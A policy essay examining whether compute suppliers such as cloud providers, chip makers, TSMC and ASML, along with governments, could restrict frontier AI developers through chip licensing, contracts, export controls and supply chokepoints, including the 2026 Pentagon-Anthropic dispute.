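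The Chip Security Act directs the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location of advanced chips sent abroad or keeping an inventory of them. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allowed regular inspections of the buyer's premises, or regular certificates from an American company that all the chips were accounted for, instead of a signal from the chip. An amendment that the US House of Representatives (2025) considered later that summer gave the department a year after the law passed to introduce the requirement. The final version may differ on both the permitted methods and the deadline.

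In March 2026 the chip industry's trade association called the requirements new, untested and potentially unfeasible. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could certainly comply, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this or put it in writing. However, its decision to impose Fleet Intelligence on foreign neoclouds suggests that it no longer considers tracking impossible.

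The Act has two large gaps as a means of correcting frontier developers. It covers only chips sent abroad, but many of the largest sites that the five developers use are in the United States. It would also let the authorities find a chip but not disable it. Moreover, a chip's location does not reliably show who is using it, since one data centre can serve OpenAI and a bank at the same time.

### Chips that need permission to run

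Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027, Infobae reports. It would require anyone operating an advanced chip to have a licence, and each chip to verify its licence before going online. Whoever issued the licences could then stop chips that were already installed, a power that otherwise belongs to the cloud provider or owner. If licences lasted a month, refusing to renew them could shut down a developer's chips within a month, even in the developer's own data centre.

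Nvidia has long opposed built-in ways to disable chips. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that they would help hackers. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip that gave the US government a way to read protected messages. Researchers found serious flaws in that chip. It also notes that Nvidia's chips are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, where a sudden shutdown could be deadly.

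The last objection seems the easiest to meet, because a licence requirement could apply only to large data-centre chips. The risk of hacking is harder to dismiss. An attacker who got into the licensing system might be able to shut down much of the world's AI compute, or issue licences to a developer that was supposed to have none. Nvidia also warns that built-in controls would damage trust in American technology, and China's cybersecurity regulator has already asked the company whether location features could serve as backdoors. Foreign customers who shared that worry would have another reason to buy chips elsewhere.

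The table compares the measures by how precisely a supplier or government could aim them.

| Measure | Could it single out one developer? | Who else would it affect? | Would it stop installed chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A designer refuses a named buyer | Only if the developer cannot rent the chips or buy them through others | The buyer's own customers | No |
| A designer stops shipments to a country | No | Every buyer in that country | No |
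| TSMC or a memory maker supplies less to one designer | Only roughly | All of that designer's customers | No |
| TSMC stops making accelerators | No | All AI users | No |
| ASML stops selling EUV machines | No | All users of advanced chips, including phone makers | No |
| Chips report their location | No, but it could help enforce a refusal | Every owner of the chips covered | No |
| Chips need a licence to run | Yes, if each licence names the user | Other tenants, if they share the licence | Yes, if the chips have the feature |

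Chips already in use may lack the hardware to enforce a licence securely, so the requirement might have to start with new chips. If every new chip needed a licence from a certain date and compute kept tripling each year, two-thirds of the world's compute would need one after a year and eight-ninths after two. But if suppliers stopped delivering chips in the meantime, developers would go on using the old ones, which nobody could switch off remotely. A government that wanted this kind of control would therefore have to let suppliers keep delivering new chips until enough were in use.

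## Would suppliers act against their own customers?

Legal scholars call a company in this position a gatekeeper. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, used the word for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. For example, a company that wants to publish false accounts needs an auditor's signature, and an honest auditor refuses to sign.

Kraakman asked when the law should penalise gatekeepers who fail to refuse wrongdoers. He thought such penalties were likely to work only under four conditions. The table lists these conditions, with dangerous AI development in place of misconduct.

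| Condition | Cloud providers | Chip designers and TSMC |
|---|---|---|
| The misconduct is serious, and penalties on the wrongdoer can't deter it | Plausible for catastrophic risks | The same |
| Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to refuse | Probably true | Probably true |
| A gatekeeper can reliably stop the misconduct, whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has | Only if several refuse together | TSMC can for new chips, Nvidia for some developers |
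| The law can get gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost | Yes for the size of a training run, no for its danger | No, they would need a warning from someone else |

Penalties on developers may deter too little because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. If an accident did $10 trillion of damage, a developer worth $2 trillion would bear at most a fifth of the cost. But OpenAI and Anthropic are large, well-known American companies, and a government with the right laws could also inspect them or order them to stop. Making suppliers responsible as well is worthwhile only if it adds something to that direct approach, for instance because a supplier can act under its contract before any such law exists.

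Suppliers' finances suggest that most would be reluctant to refuse dangerous customers, so a law may be needed to make them.

### What a refusal would cost the supplier

Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* that Anthropic provided 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. That was about $5 billion out of $14.6 billion. SpaceX's own report lists the customer only as "Customer B". Once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, Anthropic will pay $9.3 billion a quarter, which would be about half of SpaceX's revenue if its revenue from other sources stayed the same.

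The cost of refusing depends on how quickly SpaceX could find another tenant. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in June that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". SpaceX had a reason to say this, because it was arguing that it didn't have to publish the contracts since its business did not substantially depend on them. Still, chips were scarce, so the claim is believable. If the machines stood empty for two months and then earned the same rent, SpaceX would lose about $6 billion. It could lose far more during a glut. A shortage therefore makes refusal cheaper for the supplier as well as more damaging to the developer.

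Broadcom would find it much harder to walk away. It has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion towards leasing its hardware (Dina, 2026, *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*). The loan would be in convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares. Broadcom would earn 9 per cent interest, rising to 13 per cent if Anthropic missed certain revenue conditions (UA.News, *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*).

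Broadcom has also guaranteed part of a separate $63 billion deal. Three banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5 per cent of the outstanding amount, Broadcom must pay the difference. For example, if Anthropic defaulted with $50 billion outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would owe about $16 billion (72.5 per cent of $50 billion, minus $20 billion). UA.News puts Broadcom's maximum liability at about $43 billion.

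An analyst at KBRA, a ratings agency, pointed out that Google's TPUs are harder to lease again than Nvidia's chips, because fewer companies can use them. Broadcom would therefore need a very strong reason to refuse a customer that owed it money, while holding a guarantee on equipment that would be hard to lease to anyone else.

Loans give a supplier some power. Google and AMD tie part of their funding for Anthropic to lease obligations or to getting their equipment running, and some payment or performance defaults could make much of what Anthropic owes on its leases due at once. But these terms protect lenders against a customer that cannot pay or perform, and a developer can meet every payment while training something dangerous.

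Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have also invested in Anthropic. Microsoft owned roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI after that company's restructuring in October 2025. A supplier that refuses to serve a developer it partly owns can lose more on its stake than in sales. Suppose a cloud provider owns a tenth of a developer worth $2 trillion, about the valuation Anthropic was seeking, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). If the provider's refusal cut the developer's value by 15 per cent, the provider would lose $30 billion on its stake. For comparison, Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon average about $11 billion a year.

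Shareholders might also have more reason to prevent a disaster, since it could make their shares worthless. Normally they could use their votes to press for more caution. But the Anthropic shares held mainly by "strategic business partners" have no votes on ordinary matters, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* identifies Google and Amazon as holders. One special share gives the co-founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. Google and Amazon have billions of dollars to lose if they refuse to supply Anthropic, but they cannot seek a milder correction by voting on ordinary matters.

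### When the supplier is also a competitor

Google, Amazon and Microsoft also have a reason to refuse to supply Anthropic, because they compete with it. Anthropic told investors that these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). They could also learn how much compute Anthropic needs and use that in their own plans. In the confidential draft that Reuters saw, Anthropic said that relying on so few partners could create conflicts of interest and "adversely affect our access to compute". It gave a similar warning about Broadcom's role as both supplier and lender.

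Cloud providers could also favour their own models in pricing, placement or access to capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Another NDTV Profit article describes the risk as access being "curtailed, repriced, or constrained", though that wording may not be Anthropic's. This second article is not very reliable, because NDTV Profit published it with a chatbot's remarks about the article's length still in the text.

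These warnings are about competition for chips, not safety. Anthropic fears that a cloud provider will withhold chips to use them itself, and the provider might want them most when both companies are racing to train similar models. A refusal would then slow one developer and speed up another. Google would also be a poor judge of a risky training method if Google DeepMind used it too. Even if Google found a real danger at Anthropic, outsiders would have good reason to suspect Google's motives.

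TSMC and the memory makers don't have this problem, since they don't sell frontier models. Their refusals would be easier to believe, but they know much less about what developers are doing.

Amazon and Google could also take a more precise step than switching off chips by declining to offer one model on their cloud marketplaces while still selling the others. Businesses can buy access to Anthropic's Claude models through these marketplaces, which accounted for 47 per cent of Anthropic's 2025 sales. Withholding a model would not stop training, and customers could still buy it directly from Anthropic, but it would slow a dangerous model's spread. It would also cost the platforms fairly little. Reuters calculates that they earned about $351 million in fees from these sales in 2025, or 16 cents per dollar of sales, which is tiny compared with their compute contracts. Anthropic's revenue has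 grown a lot since then, so the fees have probably grown too.

### What the contracts allow

Anthropic's long contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft mainly protect the suppliers' income, because Anthropic has to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. But Sean (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic pays only as the supplier delivers the capacity. A cloud provider that withheld its chips could not expect Anthropic to keep paying for them.

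A breach by the developer would give the supplier grounds to end the contract. Cloud providers' standard terms also usually let them suspend a customer quickly for illegal use or for threatening the security of others. Amazon's standard customer agreement, for example, allows immediate suspension if a customer's use poses a security risk. Very large customers negotiate their own terms, which may differ and are often secret.

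Ordinary contract terms help a provider least before anyone gets hurt, when correction is most useful. If an AI agent running on a provider's machines broke into another company's computers, the provider would have a strong case for suspending at least the affected service under terms like Amazon's. It would have a weaker case if a model had only done alarmingly well in a test of hacking skill, because the developer would have broken no rule. A provider that cut off the developer in that situation could face a claim for breach of contract.

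The companies could solve this by agreeing on a safety clause in advance. It might let a provider suspend a training run for 30 days if a named outside evaluator found a specified danger. A long contract would help here, because the developer would have to come back when the suspension ended. But neither company has much reason to push for such a clause when the developer is short of compute and the provider is competing for a contract worth tens of billions of dollars.

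### Musk's right to reclaim the compute

After SpaceX leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic in May 2026, Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison, a software developer who quoted the posts on his blog, wrote that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm, and called this a new supply risk for Anthropic.

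It is unclear whether the right exists. Fortune (2026) and Euronews (2026) both noted that the press release did not mention the safety condition and that nobody had confirmed it was in the contract. The terms that Cape Fear Advisors quotes from the two companies' filings allow an exit on 90 days' notice but include no safety condition.

SpaceX doesn't need a safety condition if it is prepared to wait, because it can give notice for any reason from early 2027. The earliest it could leave is some time in April for one contract and between late May and late June for the other, depending on the exact dates. Under the June terms, it could have given notice from about August 2026, but the October amendments added months to the wait and more than doubled the monthly payments. Musk said in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term, so SpaceX has since given up some of the flexibility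 it wanted.

A 90-day exit is too slow for an emergency like OpenAI's in September, which was over within two weeks. It might work against a practice that a developer refused to change for several months. But it would give the developer three months to copy its models elsewhere and look for other chips.

Musk's record makes it hard to predict how he would use this power. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that in February 2026 he called Claude "misanthropic and evil" over what he saw as bias against certain groups. Three months later, after spending time with Anthropic's senior staff, he was impressed enough to rent the company a data centre. In November, unconfirmed notes from a meeting between Anthropic and analysts suggested that the SpaceX contract would end by mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite, according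 to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). Nobody had reported a cancellation notice by 17 November.

Other suppliers have promised less. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on AI. It covers how each company manages its own AI, including internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, but does not address whom a company should refuse to supply. The reported signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Of these, only Nvidia mainly supplies the others, though it also releases some AI models of its own. Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and TSMC were not on the list.

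### When cloud providers have refused

Cloud providers have cut off controversial customers before. Three cases are particularly well known.

| Date | Provider and customer | Stated grounds | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2010 | Amazon and WikiLeaks, which was publishing secret US diplomatic cables | WikiLeaks did not own the documents and might endanger people named in them | WikiLeaks moved to hosts in Europe almost at once |
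| January 2021 | Amazon and Parler, a social network popular with Trump supporters | Parler could not or would not remove posts that encouraged violence | Parler was offline for about five weeks |
| September 2025 | Microsoft and an Israeli military intelligence unit | Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians | The unit lost some services and reportedly moved its data elsewhere |

Amazon acted quickly against Parler, a social network it hosted. It had sent Parler 98 examples of violent posts over several weeks. On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, it gave Parler little more than a day's notice that it would stop hosting the site. Parler sued, but on 21 January a federal judge refused to make Amazon restore the service. Apple and Google had already removed Parler from their app stores. Parler came back in mid-February with a smaller hosting company.

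Microsoft's case is closer to what correcting a frontier developer would require. The Guardian and two partner publications reported in August 2025 that the Israeli unit was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened an inquiry, which it said relied on its own business records, such as accounts and internal messages, without looking at the customer's content. Those records supported parts of the report, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft then disabled particular storage and AI services while continuing other work for the Israeli military. So a provider can investigate a customer without reading its data and stop part of what that customer does. But Microsoft had not discovered the problem itself, and the unit had reportedly moved the data before Microsoft acted.

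Publicity and political pressure made all three refusals easier. A senator's staff had asked Amazon about WikiLeaks, although Amazon denied that this was why it acted. None of the customers accounted for much of the provider's revenue, and none competed with it in AI. Like Nvidia's refusal to sell to Megaspeed, these cases make it plausible that a provider would act after a public scandal, but they are weak evidence that it would give up a third of its revenue over a risk that had not yet harmed anyone.

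It is unclear whether a cloud provider has ever cut off a frontier developer because the developer's AI was unsafe. Both companies would have reason to keep a short suspension quiet, since news of it could alarm the developer's customers and the provider's other tenants.

### Could suppliers agree to refuse together?

A refusal by cloud providers works only if several of them join it, and competition law makes that risky. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, including many agreements between competitors not to deal with a particular customer.

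Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court ruled against dress manufacturers who had jointly refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. It said the boycott would have been illegal even if the copying was also illegal. In 1978 it rejected a society of engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. Cloud providers who jointly refused to serve a developer because they thought it too dangerous would be relying on a similar argument.

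Courts often weigh a joint refusal's effects on competition rather than condemning it automatically, and they have been more tolerant of industry bodies that set genuine technical standards. But companies are most likely to lose quickly in court when they together control something their target needs to compete. A blocking set is such a group, so the boycotts most likely to stop a developer would also be among the hardest to defend. European law also restricts joint refusals, though it can exempt agreements whose benefits outweigh the harm to competition.

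A company acting alone has much more freedom to choose its customers than companies acting together. Parler accused Amazon of conspiring with Twitter, but the judge found hardly any evidence of an agreement. A monopolist acting alone may still break the law if it refuses a customer to protect its monopoly, and European law can require a dominant company to supply something that others cannot do without. TSMC and Nvidia would need to consider both rules. TSMC could explain a refusal on safety grounds more easily than Google could, because TSMC has no AI model that competes with the developer's.

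Suppliers could also reach the same decision separately. If an outside evaluator published a finding that a model was dangerous, each cloud provider could decide whether to act without talking to the others. But a provider that can't ask what its competitors will do has to worry that it will lose the customer to one of them, and that the danger will continue on the competitor's chips.

Governments can reduce the legal risk. The US Defense Production Act, for example, lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives those companies a defence against competition claims. Officials would have to approve and supervise the agreement.

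### Is the concentration itself the danger?

Many competition scholars and regulators want fewer bottlenecks in AI, including the ones that would make correction through suppliers easier. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic's partnerships with its backers, Amazon and Google. They reported in January 2025 that such deals could limit other companies' access to compute, make it harder for developers to switch providers, and give cloud companies sensitive information about those developers. In July 2025, an inquiry by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that Amazon and Microsoft each had significant market power in cloud services.

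Anthropic's warnings to investors describe much the same dangers from the customer's side. A supplier that can stop a reckless developer can also overcharge a careful one, copy its plans, or withhold chips from it, because nothing inherent in the supplier's power limits its use to dangerous cases.

Some proposed remedies would weaken suppliers as correction points. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have proposed rules to stop companies with power over AI infrastructure from discriminating between customers. Regulators have also looked for ways to make switching between clouds cheaper. If these measures worked, a developer that lost one provider could replace it more easily, and more companies would have to refuse to serve it before a correction had much effect.

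Turning private companies into enforcers has its own drawback. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo (2020) studies laws that make companies inspect and discipline the businesses they deal with. He sees these laws as a promising tool for regulators with few resources, but warns that badly designed ones create "unaccountable authority". A cloud provider that could shut down a developer on suspicion would have more power than many public agencies, without their duty to publish reasons or hear an appeal.

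Defenders of correction through suppliers can reply that a government can supervise this power. A few companies are easier to watch than many, and the rules for suspensions could require an independent finding of danger, written reasons, a quick appeal and an end date. The staff who handle suspensions could work separately from those who build the supplier's own models.

Such rules need not conflict with a duty to treat customers equally. An electricity company usually has to connect any household that pays, yet it can cut off a house with dangerous wiring. But inspectors know what dangerous wiring looks like, and the company isn't disconnecting a competitor whose customers it could win. A similar rule for compute would need an agreed test of dangerous AI development, and someone other than Google, Amazon or Microsoft to apply it.

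## Do governments hold the leverage that suppliers appear to hold?

A government is one candidate for applying such a test. Governments already decide where many advanced chips may go. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how a state can use private companies to put pressure on others. Businesses build international networks to save money, and traffic tends to concentrate in a few hubs because each newcomer gains most by joining the hub that others already use. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect information about everyone who uses it (the "panopticon effect") and may also be able to cut users off (the "chokepoint effect").

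The United States and its European allies have used both effects through SWIFT, the Belgian service that carries payment instructions between banks. The US government obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorist money after 2001, and Iranian banks lost access in 2012. The US government had less power over the internet. It could make American internet companies hand over data, but it had no legal means of ordering them to cut off another country. A government therefore needs both authority over a hub and the laws and agencies that let it give the order it wants.

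Other scholars doubt that such power lasts. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argued that global networks have several possible hubs, that dependence runs in both directions, and that lopsided relationships tend to even out. Farrell and Newman reply that important networks have become more centralised, and that users find it hard to leave a hub unless many others leave too. TSMC's share of leading-edge manufacturing fits Farrell and Newman's account, at least for now.

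### How many governments would have to act?

The table replaces the companies in each blocking set with the governments of the countries where they have their headquarters.

| Layer | Companies that would have to refuse all five developers | Home governments |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers and other chip owners | 10 or more | United States for nine of the ten known companies; United Kingdom for Nscale |
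| Chip designers | 3; 4 from 2027 | United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3 | South Korea for SK Hynix and Samsung; United States for Micron |
| Leading-edge foundry | 1 | Taiwan |
| EUV lithography | 1 | Netherlands |

The difference between government and supplier leverage is greatest at the cloud layer, where refusals take effect fastest. Ten companies would struggle to agree to refuse service, and might break competition law if they did, but nearly all of them are subject to one government's authority.

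*How AI Chips Became a Tool of Global Power* (2025), from the Dutch research institute Clingendael, describes a supply chain in which the United States, Europe and Asia depend on each other. Some countries that are not in the table also matter. Japan's Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that coat wafers for EUV printing. According to *Challenges to Chokepoints*, an essay by Dylan, a former head of policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, Germany's Zeiss is the only maker of the mirrors in ASML's EUV machines.

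Because each of these companies depends on the one before it in the supply chain, several governments could each halt part of the chain by acting alone. But a government that tried would have to withstand pressure from all the others, so it matters which governments can keep an order in force.

### How an American rule reaches a factory in Taiwan

The United States can reach companies abroad through its foreign direct product rule. Simplified, the rule asks two questions about an item made outside the country:

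1. Did the manufacturer use certain American technology or software, or make the item in a plant that relies on equipment derived from them?
2. Is the item of a kind that the rule covers, and is it going to a country or company that the rule names?

If both answers are yes, the manufacturer needs an American licence, even if the item never enters the United States. The first answer is yes for practically every advanced chip TSMC makes, because its factories use American machines and its customers use American design software.

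In May 2020 the US government extended its export rules to cover chips made for Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. TSMC stopped accepting Huawei's orders and made its last shipments to the company that September. Huawei had provided about 14 per cent of TSMC's revenue in 2019, but TSMC's total revenue still grew strongly in 2020 because other customers wanted the capacity. A supplier can therefore drop a very large customer within four months when the law requires it and demand is high.

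The United States can also claim authority over a foreign product because of the American parts inside it. For most sales to China, US rules apply only if American parts make up more than 25 per cent of the product's value. In October 2023 the US government lowered that threshold to zero for some of ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type than EUV, so a single American component was enough to bring them under US rules.

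The Dutch government had restricted ASML's better DUV machines that June, requiring licences for those that could line up each new circuit layer with the one below to within 1.50 nanometres. The American rule covered machines with alignment errors between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres. The Netherlands had been resisting that policy, but in September 2024 it adopted the same range. The United States stopped applying its own rule to those machines, which gave the Dutch back control over the licences.

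### The controls since 2019

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The Netherlands, under US pressure, withholds EUV machines from China |
| May 2020 | The United States cuts Huawei off from TSMC |
| October 2022 | The United States restricts advanced AI chips and 11 types of chip-making equipment |
| 2023 | The Netherlands and Japan restrict chip-making equipment; in October the United States tightens its chip limits |
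| October–November 2024 | TSMC stops supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer; the United States orders TSMC to stop shipping advanced AI chips to Chinese customers |
| December 2024 | The United States extends its foreign-product rule to more equipment and to high-bandwidth memory |
| January–May 2025 | President Biden issues a worldwide "diffusion rule" for AI chips; President Trump drops it before companies have to comply |
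| April–August 2025 | Trump blocks sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then allows them in return for 15 per cent of the revenue |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Trump allows sales of the faster H200, with the government taking 25 per cent |
| November 2026 | The Commerce Department restricts remote access to advanced chips |

The 2022 chip limit tested both a chip's speed and how quickly it could exchange data with other chips. The speed threshold was 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia slowed the connections on its best chips and went on selling them legally in China for about a year. The 2023 rule dropped the connection test, so Nvidia designed the much slower H20.

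An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The H20 scores about 2,400. The H200 is as fast as the H100 and has more memory, so the H200, which Trump allowed in December 2025, was more than six times as fast as the H20, which he had blocked in April. The revenue shares also gave the government a financial reason to approve sales. By late 2026 policy was tightening again, with the remote-access rule in force and several chip bills before Congress.

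The diffusion rule would have gone much further by having the United States ration compute worldwide. It divided countries into close allies, barred countries such as China, and everyone else, and it limited most countries in the last group to roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents over three years unless they obtained exceptions. Its withdrawal shows how quickly a new president can change such a policy.

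### What TSMC missed

In the Sophgo case, a supplier acted before the government gave a specific order. In October 2024, TechInsights, a company that takes electronics apart to study them, found a TSMC-made die (the piece of silicon that carries the circuits) in one of Huawei's AI accelerators. The die matched a product that TSMC was making for Sophgo. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the US government. The following month, the government ordered a broader halt. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

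TSMC acted quickly once it knew, but it had already made many dies. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, later estimated that more than two million reached Huawei, enough for up to a million of its newer accelerators, which use two dies each. The largest known leak in the controls came through orders that TSMC had accepted in the normal way, and an outside company discovered it.

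TSMC was also obeying an existing law, and Reuters reported in 2025 that the company might be fined $1 billion or more under it. The case is better evidence that suppliers respond to legal risk than that they would voluntarily correct a dangerous customer.

### How much compute did China lose?

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about a million H100-equivalents, excluding smuggled chips. OpenAI alone was using 1.74 million. Before export controls tightened, Nvidia had typically earned 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue in China. Shares of compute and revenue are different measures, but the gap is large enough to suggest a real loss of access to chips.

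A separate dataset of AI supercomputers from Epoch AI put China's share at about 15 per cent in early 2025, against 75 per cent for the United States. It counted only the machines researchers could find, a small part of the world total, and sorted them by location rather than owner. Both estimates put China far behind, but the size of the gap is very uncertain.

Smuggling narrowed the gap somewhat. The Center for a New American Security, another think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If each was about as fast as an H100, 140,000 chips would equal 14 per cent of the compute that Chinese companies legally owned at the end of 2025.

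Export controls were only one cause of the shortfall. American companies also spent far more on data centres, and Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20 after the United States allowed it. Nobody can observe how much China would have bought without the controls, so the estimates are more reliable for China's position than for the effect of the controls.

Delays weakened the controls on machines too. The United States and the Netherlands agreed on DUV limits in January 2023, but the Dutch government licensed ASML to ship machines to China through January 2024. According to Dylan, ASML reportedly shipped 21 machines there in October 2023 and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023. A buyer that sees a restriction coming can stock up, and a frontier developer presumably would.

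Chinese companies trained strong models despite a large loss of compute. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, one of the chips Nvidia had adapted to the 2022 limits. Its founder had said earlier that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for the company than money. Years of controls by several governments seem to have made Chinese AI development slower and more expensive, but they haven't stopped it.

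### Does ASML give the Netherlands leverage?

Dylan concludes that, despite ASML's monopoly, control of the company by itself gave the Dutch government little leverage over the United States. He draws on interviews with senior former American and Dutch officials about the DUV negotiations of 2022 to 2024.

Some evidence suggests that governments' leverage is limited. The US controls of October 2022 hurt American equipment makers such as Lam Research, and a US official publicly called them a "down payment" towards getting allies to follow. The United States seems to have accepted this harm to its own companies to get Dutch cooperation, but the Dutch still took months to introduce their own controls.

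But the American and Dutch governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and the Americans would not have accepted the cost of the 2022 controls without expecting them to slow Chinese chip production. When it became clear how many machines ASML was still shipping, the Dutch government revoked licences for some of the most advanced ones. Throughout the talks, the United States could have used its foreign-product rule, which one former official called a "pistol on the table". It held back mainly because the Biden administration wanted to work with allies rather than coerce them. None of the former American officials gave fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason.

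ASML's dependence on the United States helps explain this. ASML makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, and its San Diego subsidiary supplies their light source. It also relies on American-designed chips and design software. If the Netherlands stopped deliveries, the United States could respond by shutting down much of ASML's business.

Dylan infers that a middle-sized country has real leverage only if:

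- the larger power cannot easily replace what the country controls;
- losing it would cost the larger power more than it would cost the country; and
- the country can withstand escalation, including in unrelated areas such as finance or defence, for long enough.

The Netherlands clearly meets only the first condition. The evidence about bargaining is persuasive, though former officials may remember having more control than they did. But the negotiations were about sales to China. The Dutch never threatened to withhold machines from TSMC or Intel, so the case does not show how the United States would have reacted to such a threat.

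The second condition also depends on what each side thinks is at stake. A Dutch government that expected an AI catastrophe might accept enormous losses to prevent one. But stopping EUV sales would take years to slow the growth of compute, while American retaliation could begin within days, so the Netherlands would suffer long before any frontier developer ran short of chips.

Taiwan could act faster through TSMC, but it depends on American weapons and political support against China. Taiwan has tried this kind of pressure on a weaker country. In September 2025 it announced limits on chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over its diplomatic office there, but suspended the limits within days. South Korea also relies on the United States for its defence.

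### Retaliation and lobbying

China is better placed than the Netherlands to retaliate because it processes most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and some chip-making equipment. In December 2024, one day after the United States announced new chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the country. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it began requiring licences for seven rare earths, and some car factories soon ran short of magnets.

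That October, China announced a rule much like the American one. Some foreign-made products would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. Three weeks later, Trump and President Xi Jinping reached a truce. For one year, China suspended the new controls and the United States suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by companies already on its lists.

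The Netherlands had a similar experience. In September 2025 its government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, carmakers began to run short of chips, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November.

A government that restricts compute for safety reasons may later give up the restriction in exchange for something unrelated, such as magnets or lower tariffs. A restriction that must last several years to slow AI development has to survive every trade negotiation in that time.

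Suppliers also influence governments. Nvidia campaigned against the diffusion rule and the Gain AI Act, and Jensen Huang met Trump shortly before Trump reversed the H20 decision. In the DUV talks, ASML sometimes joined the Dutch government in negotiating directly with the Americans. This doesn't prove that lobbying decided the outcome, because officials also argued that selling slower chips would keep China dependent on American technology. But the companies that a government would use to correct developers have the money and access to argue against being used that way.

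### The order that could have cut off Anthropic

The US government came close to using suppliers against a domestic developer in February 2026. Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War) wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, partly because it thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

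On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and stop it from working with the department's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later noted that these threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

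On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then posted that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The post made no exception for cloud services, chips or investments.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all sell cloud services to the military. Read literally, Hegseth's order would have made Amazon and Google choose between their military contracts and Anthropic. At the end of 2025, those two companies made up Anthropic's whole blocking set at the cloud layer, so if both had chosen the Pentagon, Anthropic would have lost nearly all its compute. One official's order could have brought about a joint withdrawal that the companies could hardly have arranged among themselves.

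The formal designations that followed in March were much narrower. Both restricted the use of Claude in government work but did not prohibit anyone from supplying Anthropic with compute. Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says that Hegseth used two separate laws and that no US company had publicly received such a label before.

| Measure | What it meant for cloud and chip suppliers | What the courts decided |
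|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Read literally, any supplier with military business had to stop dealing with Anthropic | Unlawful; the government conceded that no statute authorised it |
| Designation under section 3252 of the defence procurement law | They could not include Claude in certain national security systems | Unlawful (district court, 27 August) |
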